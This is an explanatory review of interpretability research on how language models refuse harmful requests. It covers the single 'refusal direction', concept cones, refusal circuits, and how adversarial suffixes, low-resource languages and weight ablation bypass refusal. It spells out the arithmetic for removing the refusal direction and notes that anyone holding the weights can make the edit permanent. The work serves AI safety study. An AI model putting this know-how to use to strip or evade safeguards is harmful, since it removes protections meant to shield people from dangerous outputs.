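# Internal safety pathways in language models and why prompts can be found that circumvent them

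## How models come to refuse and how researchers look inside them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Assistants that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests. *Refusal* here means declining to help with a request that the model's developers trained it to treat as harmful, such as one for help breaking into a computer network. A *bypass prompt*, better known as a jailbreak, is an input that gets the model to answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. Users began sharing bypass prompts for ChatGPT soon after its release.

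Researchers can now partly trace how a model comes to refuse a request. They look for a *safety pathway*, the chain of internal computations that leads from recognising harm in a request to refusing it. They ask whether the pathway's structure explains why some prompts bypass refusal and how easily people find such prompts.

### How training produces refusal

Developers start from a *base model*, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. It continues a dangerous question with whatever text its training data made likely, although researchers can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones by its internal state. Further training turns it into an assistant. Meta's Llama-2-chat, which studies of model internals often use, went through two further stages (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM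 Jailbreaking*). The first was supervised training on dialogues. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. *Safety training* is the part of this further training that teaches refusal, and it adjusts the same network that learned to predict text. Companies often add separate filters around a model, but these are not part of its internal safety pathway.

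Studies of model internals start from an explanation that was reached without examining them. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced bypass prompts to two faults in training, one of which they called *competing objectives*. Developers train an assistant to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. A prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or writing an improbable continuation. The conflict is part of the training itself. For example, the objective used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT teaches safe behaviour but also penalises drift away from the base model.

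The other fault is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and obey requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues saw this with a text encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow. The more capable GPT-4 could follow requests written in it, and it answered about a third of the harmful ones.

Researchers tested 30 methods of circumventing refusals on the leading models of early 2023, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests. For two methods that rely on a conflict between the model's training objectives, they also ran controls that kept the form of the prompt but removed the conflict. On GPT-4, the success rate fell from 22 to 6 per cent for one method and from 25 per cent to zero for the other. This is decent evidence that the conflict made the methods succeed, though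 the set of requests was small. Training against one known kind of prompt did not protect a model from other kinds. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt, even when the request inside it was harmless, but for each of the 32 harmful requests some other method succeeded.

Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of these commercial models and described their confirmation as indirect. Their account does not settle whether a model given a bypass prompt fails to detect the harm, as mismatched generalisation suggests, or detects it and answers anyway, as competing objectives suggest. Telling these possibilities apart requires measurements inside the network.

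### What happens to a prompt inside a transformer

Nearly all current assistants use a design called the transformer. It first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the account of the next steps that most internal studies now use. Each token's vector, called the *residual stream*, passes through the network's layers, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer's addition remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

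A layer adds to the stream twice. If h is the vector that enters the layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

h′ = h + Attention(h), and the output is h′ + MLP(h′).

After the last layer, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything that every component added to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this view central because it lets researchers split a model's behaviour into contributions from single parts. The model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine what it writes next.

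*Attention heads* move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then copies over a mixture of their information based on those weights. An *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), once a head has brought "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's vector, an MLP can combine them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

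Many properties of a text seem to correspond to a *direction* in this space of vectors. The further a vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the text has the property. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. A *circuit* is a small set of components and the connections between them that together carry out one behaviour.

Chat software wraps each request in a fixed template, which puts a few tokens between the end of the request and the first word of the reply. These *assistant-start tokens* contain nothing the user wrote, but the model computes its first word from the vector at the last of them. The LessWrong post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models refuse harmful requests much less often when these tokens are deleted. The request itself is unchanged, so some computation needed for refusal must often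 happen after the user's last word.

### The pathway hypothesis

The internal studies are based on the hypothesis that refusal involves three steps: the model recognises that the request is harmful, that information reaches the point where the answer begins, and the model produces a refusal there. "Recognises" here means only that the model's internal vectors differ between harmful and harmless requests in a way that later computation can use. If any step failed, a harmful answer would get through, and an outside observer could not tell which step had failed.

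*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate. It examines the vectors for harmful requests that models wrongly answered and harmless ones that they wrongly refused. At the last token of the request, the vectors grouped by harmfulness, whatever the model did next. At the last assistant-start token, they grouped by whether the model went on to answer or refuse, so a harmful request it was about to answer sat among the harmless ones.

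They then shifted the vectors of harmless requests along each of the two directions while asking the model whether the request could cause harm. Shifting along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The first result is more convincing than the second. A vector that promotes refusal words would favour "No" anyway, so the unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same.

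Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied the link between the steps in 18 pairs of base and safety-trained models. They scored refusal at each layer as the model's combined preference for a list of refusal words over a list of compliance words. Early attention layers did most to separate harmful from harmless requests, and in the safety-trained models late MLPs added most of the refusal. Altering the early attention outputs shifted the final refusal score. When the researchers also reset the later MLP outputs to their original values, much of that shift disappeared, so much of the effect passes through those MLPs.

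*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports measurements on a multilingual model that fit the same order. The signal for harm peaked in layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing until layer 18. The directions for harm and refusal were close to perpendicular in every layer (a cosine of 0.10 at most).

The hypothesis is safer, though, as a claim about the order of the steps than about where they happen. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that intervening on a single token induced refusal most strongly just after the harmful word, and less strongly at the final token. Refusal can evidently begin to form before the assistant-start tokens.

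Weng and colleagues also found correlations between scores and behaviour that match the different kinds of failure the hypothesis predicts. Recognition and refusal were both weak under some bypass prompts, while others showed stronger signs of recognition but little refusal. *Over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, was associated with higher recognition scores.

### Ablation, patching and steering

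The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it. To show that the information affects the model's behavior, researchers need to intervene on the model.

*Ablation* replaces a component's output with zero or its average, or removes one direction from the residual stream. If the behaviour stops, it depended on that part, at least on the inputs tested. *Steering* adds a vector to the stream. If the behaviour appears, the vector was sufficient to cause it. The evidence for the refusal direction, the best-known result in this field, comes from both tests.

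*Activation patching* is more precise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the sentence openings "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre sentence and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component with its saved value. Everything the two sentences share stays constant, so if the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark it is. Copying values from a working run into a broken one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

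The two tests can disagree. When a short text says that John and Mary go to a shop and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the small language model GPT-2 completes it with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy the name into place, and their output is enough to produce the right answer. But the model does not depend on them alone, because when researchers ablate them, backup heads that normally contribute little take over the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that GPT-2 largely kept its preference for the right name after such a removal, and that the preference weakened when the experimenters also froze the backups so that they could not respond. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the arrangement to an OR gate, in which either of two inputs is enough.

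*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the results of patching and ablation depend on different quantities, and that neither quantity limits the other without further assumptions. A component may therefore take part in refusal even if removing it leaves refusal intact, and a vector that can force a refusal may not be how the model normally refuses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that patching finds a way to control a model's behavior, which researchers too often report as the mechanism behind that behavior.

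The tools also have practical weaknesses. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and patching method can change the result. Ablation can do general damage, and if a model no longer makes sense, the fact that it stopped refusing is weak evidence about how refusal works. When Mehrbod and colleagues removed a circuit from Llama-2-chat and let the edited model write whole replies, it produced nonsense, so they used the edited model for the first token only.

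### Editing a model is different from prompting it

Ablating or steering a model requires access to its *weights*, the learned numbers that define it. Developers have them, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, but users of a closed service can only send prompts. Switching refusal off with one small edit does not prove that some prompt can do the same, though papers on steering have often given that impression.

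Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, show that being able to steer a model into an internal state does not imply that some prompt can produce the same state. Their proof treats the squared distance between the internal vectors of a steered run on one prompt and an ordinary run on any other as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is above zero. Because the possible prompts are countable, the probability that any of them matches the steered state is also zero. Building on earlier work, they extend the result from random weights to trained ones.

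The theorem concerns only exact matches, which limits what it implies about safety. The same kind of argument shows that no two different prompts ever produce identical vectors, yet models respond to many paraphrases in the same way. The practical question is whether a prompt can come close enough to the steered state to have the same effect, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

Their experiments provide stronger evidence here, although they cover mainly small models. In Llama-3.2-1B, one family of bypass prompts worked better as the prompts grew longer, while the model's internal vectors moved further from those produced by steering, so the prompts and steering got past refusal by different means. A version of Llama-3-8B with extra training against internal disturbances resisted one prompt-based attack completely, but steering still succeeded on 91 per cent of requests.

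Editing experiments can therefore show what refusal depends on. To explain a bypass prompt, researchers must also show that the prompt affects those parts of the model and that this effect causes the harmful answer.

### Counting refusals and successful attacks

These experiments usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given prompt or edit. This rate depends on how researchers decide what counts as an answer.

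The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for stock phrases. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026), following earlier studies, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of ten strings, among them "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "advise against". This method wrongly counts a reply as a refusal if it apologises and then gives full instructions, and wrongly counts a useless reply as a successful attack if it contains no stock phrase. In one of the samples from Mishra and colleagues, the model responds to a request for a program to break into a secure network by describing a social media programme to promote one. Success rates also need to be compared with a baseline, because Mishra and colleagues' phrase matching gave a rate of 56 per cent for one very small model and 4 per cent for Llama-3-8B with no attack at all.

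Many studies instead use a second language model as a judge. A judge can take meaning into account, but it applies the rules it is given. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) prints the rules for a judge that grades models acting through software tools. Under these rules, a reply that steers the user towards a legal alternative counts as a refusal, but one that declines because of a technical fault does not. The scorer marks the whole attempt as refused if any message is a refusal, so a model that objects once and then completes the task would count as safe.

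Wei and colleagues labelled the models' replies by hand and used a third category, "unclear", for replies that neither refused nor addressed the request. In the encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow, 91 per cent of its replies fell into this category. With only two categories, these confused replies would have been counted as either safe or harmful. Wei and colleagues did not grade answers for accuracy or usefulness.

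Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. On Claude v1.3, Wei and colleagues' best single method succeeded on 84 per cent of the 32 requests, but at least one of their 28 methods worked on each request. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed such tests in *EvalSafetyGap* and found that organisations use different judges, allow different numbers of attempts and give the attacker different levels of access. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two widely used tests, standardise only some of these conditions, so success rates from different papers are seldom comparable.

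Internal measurements have the same problem. In *SoK*, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) define a neuron's causal effect on safety as the change in a judge's verdict when they set the neuron to zero, so errors in the verdict become errors in the measured effect. Weng and colleagues' refusal score relies on word lists. A reader of the LessWrong post asked whether the refusal direction makes a model decline or only makes it write words like "No". The researchers replied that it may only do the latter, and that the difference deserved further study.

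## A single direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) started much of the current research into how refusal works inside a model with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They examined 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the residual stream that largely controlled refusal. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding more of it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later studies have repeated the basic result on newer models.

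### Computing the direction

The method is a subtraction. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and saved the residual stream at the assistant-start tokens. Write h(p) for the vector that a prompt p produces at one particular layer and token. The two averages and their difference are

μ = (1/128) Σ h(p), summed over the harmful instructions,

ν = (1/128) Σ h(p), summed over the harmless instructions,

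r = μ − ν.

Averaging over 128 examples roughly cancels the differences between individual requests, such as whether they concern forged cheques or explosives, so r keeps whatever consistently separates the two groups. That need not be refusal, because harmful instructions probably also mention crime more often and have a nastier tone, and r includes these differences too.

Each combination of layer and token gives its own r. The researchers tested these candidates on a separate set of instructions. For each model, they kept one that controlled refusal well and had little effect on other replies.

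To remove the direction, they scaled it to length one, which gives the unit vector r̂ = r / ‖r‖. The product r̂ · h measures how far a vector h extends along it, and removal subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂.

They removed the direction at every token and in every layer so that no later layer could restore it. They added the direction in only one layer, using h′ = h + r.

A two-dimensional example illustrates these operations. Suppose the average vector is (4, 4) for harmful instructions and (1, 0) for harmless ones. Their difference r is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with vector (5, 5) extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units along this direction. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the direction.

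Removing the direction moves both averages, (4, 4) and (1, 0), to the same point, (0.64, −0.48), so the two groups no longer differ on average, at least at the layer and token where the researchers measured the direction. Addition moves the harmless average from (1, 0) to (4, 4), where the harmful average was. Real vectors have thousands of entries, so removing one direction leaves nearly everything else in them unchanged.

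### What happened when researchers removed or added it

Arditi and colleagues tested removing the direction on 100 harmful instructions. They scored the replies by searching for stock refusal phrases and by using a judge model to assess whether the content was unsafe. All 13 models refused much less often and produced unsafe answers.

In a test on 100 harmless instructions, adding the direction to the models' activations made them begin to refuse these too. When asked for three benefits of yoga, one model declined, saying that yoga could cause serious harm.

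Together, the tests are good evidence that refusal in these models depends on the direction and that the direction is enough to produce it. The name "refusal direction" describes its effect under intervention, and Arditi and colleagues left open what concept, if any, it represents. Zhao, Huang and colleagues later separated it from a direction for harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues also warned that their method for choosing the direction was probably not the best one and that the result might not extend to larger or closed models.

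Most edited models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, though Qwen 7B and Yi 34B were exceptions. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell consistently. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

That loss was partly avoidable. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) repeated the edit on seven models, six of them newer. TruthfulQA scores fell from 61.1 to 52.8 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and from 70.8 to 63.3 per cent in Qwen 2.5 14B. When they chose a direction whose removal was meant to leave harmless replies unchanged, the loss shrank by 40 per cent on average. Some of the damage therefore came from removing other things that the averages had captured along with refusal.

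Anyone who has a model's weights can make the edit permanent by building it into them.

Models represent many contrasts in few dimensions, so it is less odd than it may seem that requests about weapons, fraud and harassment share one direction. The difference between safety and other contrasts is one of degree. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) found that the changes linked to safety were about 2.7 times as concentrated as those between English and French text or between questions and statements in Llama-3.1-8B, and about 1.9 times as concentrated in Gemma-2-9B.

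The training data may partly explain why a single direction controls refusal. Refusals in safety datasets tend to open with the same few words, so training keeps pushing the model's vectors the same way, whatever the request. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) identifies this repetition as one cause of the collapse towards a single direction, and reports that more varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions.

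### How a prompt can do what the edit does

If refusal depends on how far the activation vector extends along one direction, a prompt only has to make that one quantity small to prevent refusal. It doesn't need to subtract a vector, which a prompt cannot do, or exactly match a steered state, which Mishra, Khashabi and Liu's theorem all but rules out.

Arditi and colleagues showed that a suffix can suppress the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models. The suffix, a string of tokens with no apparent meaning, made the model answer many harmful requests when appended to them. They measured how strongly the vector at the last token, where the answer begins, pointed along the refusal direction. The alignment was high for plain harmful requests but fell close to the level of harmless instructions when they added the suffix. It stayed high when they added random tokens instead,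 so extra length or gibberish alone cannot explain the drop.

They traced the change to the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. On a plain harmful request, these heads attended mostly to the request, and adding a random suffix hardly changed that. With the bypass suffix, their attention shifted to the suffix, and they contributed less to the refusal direction.

This looks like a failure of the second step in the pathway, which carries information about harm to the start of the answer. The request is still in the prompt, and other parts of the model may represent it as harmful, but the heads that normally carry this information to the answer's first token are copying from somewhere else.

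This is a plausible account of how one suffix worked in one small model. Arditi and colleagues saw attention shift away from the request as the direction weakened, but did not test whether forcing attention back would restore refusal. Other bypass prompts may work differently, as one family of prompts did in Mishra and colleagues' experiments.

Wollschläger and colleagues later tested whether prompts can also affect refusal directions other than Arditi's. They built suffixes to suppress a second direction they had found. The suffixes weakened it considerably, and the model answered 36 per cent of the harmful requests, about as many as when the researchers removed the direction by editing. This shows that prompts can affect the second direction. It is weaker evidence of how bypass prompts usually work, because the researchers designed these suffixes to have that effect.

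Even without a strange suffix, a prompt can leave the refusal direction weakly active. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* covers 14 languages and reports that a refusal direction computed from English prompts also works in the others, so the direction seems to be shared across languages. Yet models often answer harmful requests in languages for which they had little training data. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) looked for the reason in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

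They trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers on for most languages, including some in which the models frequently gave harmful answers. In those languages, the vectors still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones but did not extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, two of the languages with the least data, the probes were close to guessing in the late layers, so the signal for harm itself had mostly disappeared by then.

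### More than one direction works

Arditi and colleagues' subtraction produces one direction for each layer and token, so it cannot show whether other directions would control refusal as well. Wollschläger and colleagues instead searched for directions by their effects. They began with a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones without changing its ordinary replies.

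This turned up whole regions of directions that control refusal. The researchers describe each region as a *concept cone*. They take N perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N and consider every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

With two perpendicular vectors, the cone is the wedge between them, and with three it is like the inside corner of a box. The λs cannot be negative because moving backwards along a refusal direction would reduce refusal.

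To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed each in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, the worst directions in each cone became much less effective, and this happened with fewer dimensions in small models. Small models may have less room for these directions, since the vectors in Qwen 2.5 1.5B have 1,536 entries and those in the 14B version have 5,120.

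All these directions could still be different ways of controlling one mechanism, even if they are perpendicular, because later layers can mix what was separate in earlier ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found such mixing between Arditi's refusal direction and another perpendicular to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore set a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one doesn't change how closely the model's vectors align with the other in any layer. Several refusal directions still qualified, although each new one was less effective than those before. Gemma 2 2B gave harmful answers more often with each additional direction removed, and removing four or more had a greater effect than removing Arditi's direction alone. Combining Arditi-style directions from different layers brought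 no such gain.

This is convincing evidence that the refusal direction is not unique. I am less sure of the further claim that refusal has several separate mechanisms.

This kind of search can find vectors that force an outcome even if the model does not normally use them. The researchers also trained every direction towards the same target replies, which they had produced with Arditi's direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

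Studies using other methods also find a main direction alongside others. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety training shifted the vectors of Llama 3 8B. One dominant direction controlled refusal, and smaller ones perpendicular to it carried other features relevant to safety. *Skin-Deep* (2026) used a different statistical method to derive a five-dimensional safety subspace. In five of eight models, Arditi's direction lay within 20 degrees of this subspace, whereas a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions would lie nearly 90 degrees from it.

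### Different reasons for refusing

Arditi and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests, but assistants also decline requests that leave out information they need or ask for something they cannot do, such as tasting food. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of requests. Six categories covered safety, content policy or professional advice, two covered requests beyond the model's abilities, two covered incomplete or unanswerable requests, and one covered harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

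In Gemma 2 9B, the directions were clearly different. The cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees), and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to the other directions.

Despite these differences, the directions had similar effects when used for steering. The researchers used 200 test prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, adding any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates above 90 per cent. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B behaved similarly for most directions, but the one for incomplete requests had almost no effect on Qwen.

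These figures alone would be weak evidence, because any two directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will give similar figures. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together at lower strengths, which is more informative. The wording of the replies did change with the direction. A direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person led to replies stressing that it is not human, while one derived from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

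Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's vector into a small number of *features*, which often have a recognisable meaning. Some features were active across many categories of refusal, while others were active in only a few and matched a particular subject or style. Steering with the ten features most typical of a category again raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Steering with random features had a much weaker and less regular effect.

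The removal experiments are harder to interpret. According to the paper, removing the direction for safety refusals made refusals collapse in the safety categories, while 30 to 50 per cent of refusals remained in the non-safety ones. But on a pool of harmful prompts drawn from all categories, removing the same direction turned only 12.5 per cent of Qwen's refusals into answers, 14.1 per cent of Llama's and 1.8 per cent of Gemma's. These results are difficult to reconcile if they describe the same intervention. On the same pool, removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 87.1 per cent of Qwen's refusals into answers, 69.5 per cent of Llama's and 81.1 per cent of Gemma's. This supports a large component shared across categories, and suggests that a direction computed from one narrow set of prompts can miss much of it.

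Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many dimensions are needed to control refusal. They compared interventions on one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and adding more brought almost no improvement. Different directions could each do this alone. Three statistical methods produced distinct directions that worked about equally well in Qwen, and two of the three worked in Llama.

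When the researchers told the models to decline every request, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, removing the safety direction did little to stop the refusals. The researchers also computed new directions from pairs of refusing and helpful replies to harmless questions. Removing as many as five of these also failed, because Llama kept refusing and Qwen's replies became incoherent.

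Some of the gap between the two cases may come from how the directions were found. The safety directions come from comparing prompts and the others from comparing replies, and one method may work less well than the other. This problem doesn't affect the finding that intervening on the safety direction fails to stop a model from refusing when it is told to refuse. That finding is good evidence that a model can produce the same words, "I cannot assist", by more than one route.

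### One dimension in behaviour

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, reached a one-dimensional result without examining any model's internals. They tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, many of them the same model with different randomness settings. Each configuration answered each of 3,150 prompts ten times, with the prompts spread across ten languages, for a total of 1.9 million responses.

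They analysed the answers as psychologists analyse exam results. In the simplest version of their approach, the probability that model j responds safely to prompt i is

P(safe) = σ(θⱼ − βᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's general robustness, βᵢ is the difficulty of the prompt, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The full version also allows for the language and for prompts that are unusually hard in a particular language. A single θ for each model makes sense only if models that are good at refusing one type of harm are generally good at refusing the others.

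Factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind many correlated scores, supported this. The strongest factor was 7.37 times as large as the next, above the ratio of 3 that the researchers required. On a second set of prompts the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

Zhang and colleagues, citing Arditi and colleagues, infer that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. This inference goes too far because their analysis compares models with one another. A company that trains its model thoroughly to refuse questions about weapons probably does the same for fraud, which would produce one strong factor even if every model had a separate mechanism for each subject. The study is better evidence about how evenly developers train their models across subjects than about what happens inside the models.

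Of the 61 configurations, 22 were most vulnerable in English, including all those of Grok and DeepSeek, so refusal is not always weakest in languages with little training data. Misunderstanding explained little of this pattern. Correcting for it changed Grok's failure rate by less than one percentage point.

### How one control can have many directions

These results do not conflict, because "single" does not have the same meaning in all of them. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal of harmful requests, and Wollschläger and colleagues showed that other directions can control it too. Joad and colleagues compared refusals with different causes, and Zhang and colleagues compared whole models by their answers.

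A small calculation shows how the internal findings could fit together. Suppose a model refuses whenever the two numbers in its vector add up to more than 6. A harmful request with the vector (5, 5) has a sum of 10, so the model refuses. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 5), which has a sum of 5, so the model answers. Removing (0, 1) instead leaves (5, 0), which has the same sum, so the model also answers. Removing (0.6, 0.8), the direction from the earlier example, leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a sum of only 0.2.

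Adding any of these directions also makes the model refuse. For example, a harmless request at (1, 0) has a sum of 1, and moving it six units along either axis raises the sum to 7, which is enough for a refusal. The two axes are perpendicular, removing one does not alter the other, and every direction between them also controls refusal. This imaginary model therefore has a two-dimensional concept cone, even though its decision depends only on the sum of the two coordinates.

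On this reading, different kinds of harm, and perhaps some other grounds for refusing, contribute to the total in different proportions. Their directions differ, but steering along any of them raises the same total. This reading would also explain why additional directions often add so little. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) studies vectors that researchers add to change another trait, such as power-seeking, and that weaken refusal as a side effect. Removing one refusal direction from such a vector usually brought attack success below that of the unsteered model. Removing more had no meaningful safety benefit and spoiled the intended change.

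The calculation is an illustration, and real models may not combine evidence so simply. It also does not account for every refusal. A model instructed to refuse still does so after the safety direction is removed, so that kind of refusal must depend on something else.

If refusal of harmful requests works roughly like this, bypass prompts are easier to explain. In the imaginary model, neither number is large enough on its own, so losing either one ends the refusal, and there is no equivalent of the backup heads in GPT-2's name-copying circuit. A prompt would only have to bring the total below the threshold, without hiding every sign of harm or imitating the edit. It could do this by drawing attention away from the request, as the suffix did in Qwen 1.8B, or by putting the request in a form that registers too weakly. Protecting Arditi's direction alone would leave other ways to lower the total,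 and Wollschläger and colleagues' suffixes show that prompts can use at least one of them.

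## Refusal circuits before and after safety training

A refusal direction is a pattern in a model's vectors. Finding one doesn't show which components produce it or whether they existed before safety training, so researchers study circuits to try to answer both questions. They look for a small set of components that can produce refusal on its own, or whose removal stops the model from refusing. The number of such sets matters for bypass prompts, because a model with several separate pathways might still refuse when one of them fails.

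### What base models can already do

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, 2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of base and chat models from five families. The classifiers did no better than guessing on the vectors that enter the first layer. A few layers later, they distinguished harmful requests from normal ones with over 95 per cent accuracy. They did about as well on base models as on chat models, so models seem to learn the distinction during pretraining.

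The accuracy probably overstates how well base models recognise harm. The harmful requests came from published safety tests, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so a classifier could also have used differences in style to tell them apart.

Zhou and colleagues then converted the vectors of middle layers directly into words. In chat models, harmful requests produced words with a negative tone and normal requests produced positive ones, and later layers turned these into the opening of a refusal or an answer. Base models did not show this pattern. The researchers concluded that models already recognize harm before safety training, which links that recognition to refusal.

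However, base models do sometimes refuse requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post by Connor Kissane and colleagues, reports that base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests and chat models refused 90 per cent, while both refused 3 per cent of harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, a refusal direction from the chat model also controlled refusal in the base model, so later training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. The results from LLaMA 1 7B were evidence against this explanation.

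Base models may have learned to refuse partly by imitating ChatGPT's refusals in recent training data, but that cannot be the whole explanation. In the discussion under *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the researchers reports that Pythia 12B, whose training data is older than ChatGPT, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests, though it often wrote nonsense.

### Splitting a model into two parts

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components behind these early refusals in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They describe all three as base models, but they used the instruction-tuned version of Mistral because the base version did not follow the instruction format reliably.

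Their method gives every neuron in the model's MLPs an on/off switch. A neuron here is one row of one weight matrix, which computes a single number, and Llama-3-8B has about a million of them. The full set of switches is called a *mask*. If z is a neuron's output and m is its switch, then

z = m z + (1 − m) z, with m equal to 1 or 0.

The first term belongs to the selected part of the model and the second to the remainder, so every neuron is in exactly one part. Both parts keep all the attention heads.

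The researchers left the model's weights unchanged and adjusted only the switches. They paired each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. Their objective favours masks under which the selected neurons make the refusal likely and the remaining neurons make the harmful answer likely. It also penalises large selections, because otherwise the search could keep neurons that contribute nothing to refusal.

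They then tested both parts on harmful requests from BeaverTails, a dataset they had not used in the search. The intact models refused 48 per cent (Llama), 35 per cent (Qwen) and 16 per cent (Mistral) of these requests. In each model, the selected part contained less than 1 per cent of the neurons and refused every request, while the remainder refused none. The test used only 50 requests, according to the appendix.

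A larger test used 159 requests from HarmBench. The researchers removed each circuit and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same weight matrices. The table gives percentages of requests. Refusals and successful attacks may not add up to 100 because different classifiers counted them.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
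|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals | 55.4 | 0.0 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Attack success | 48.4 | 91.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusals | 61.0 | 0.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success | 32.7 | 88.7 | 64.2 |
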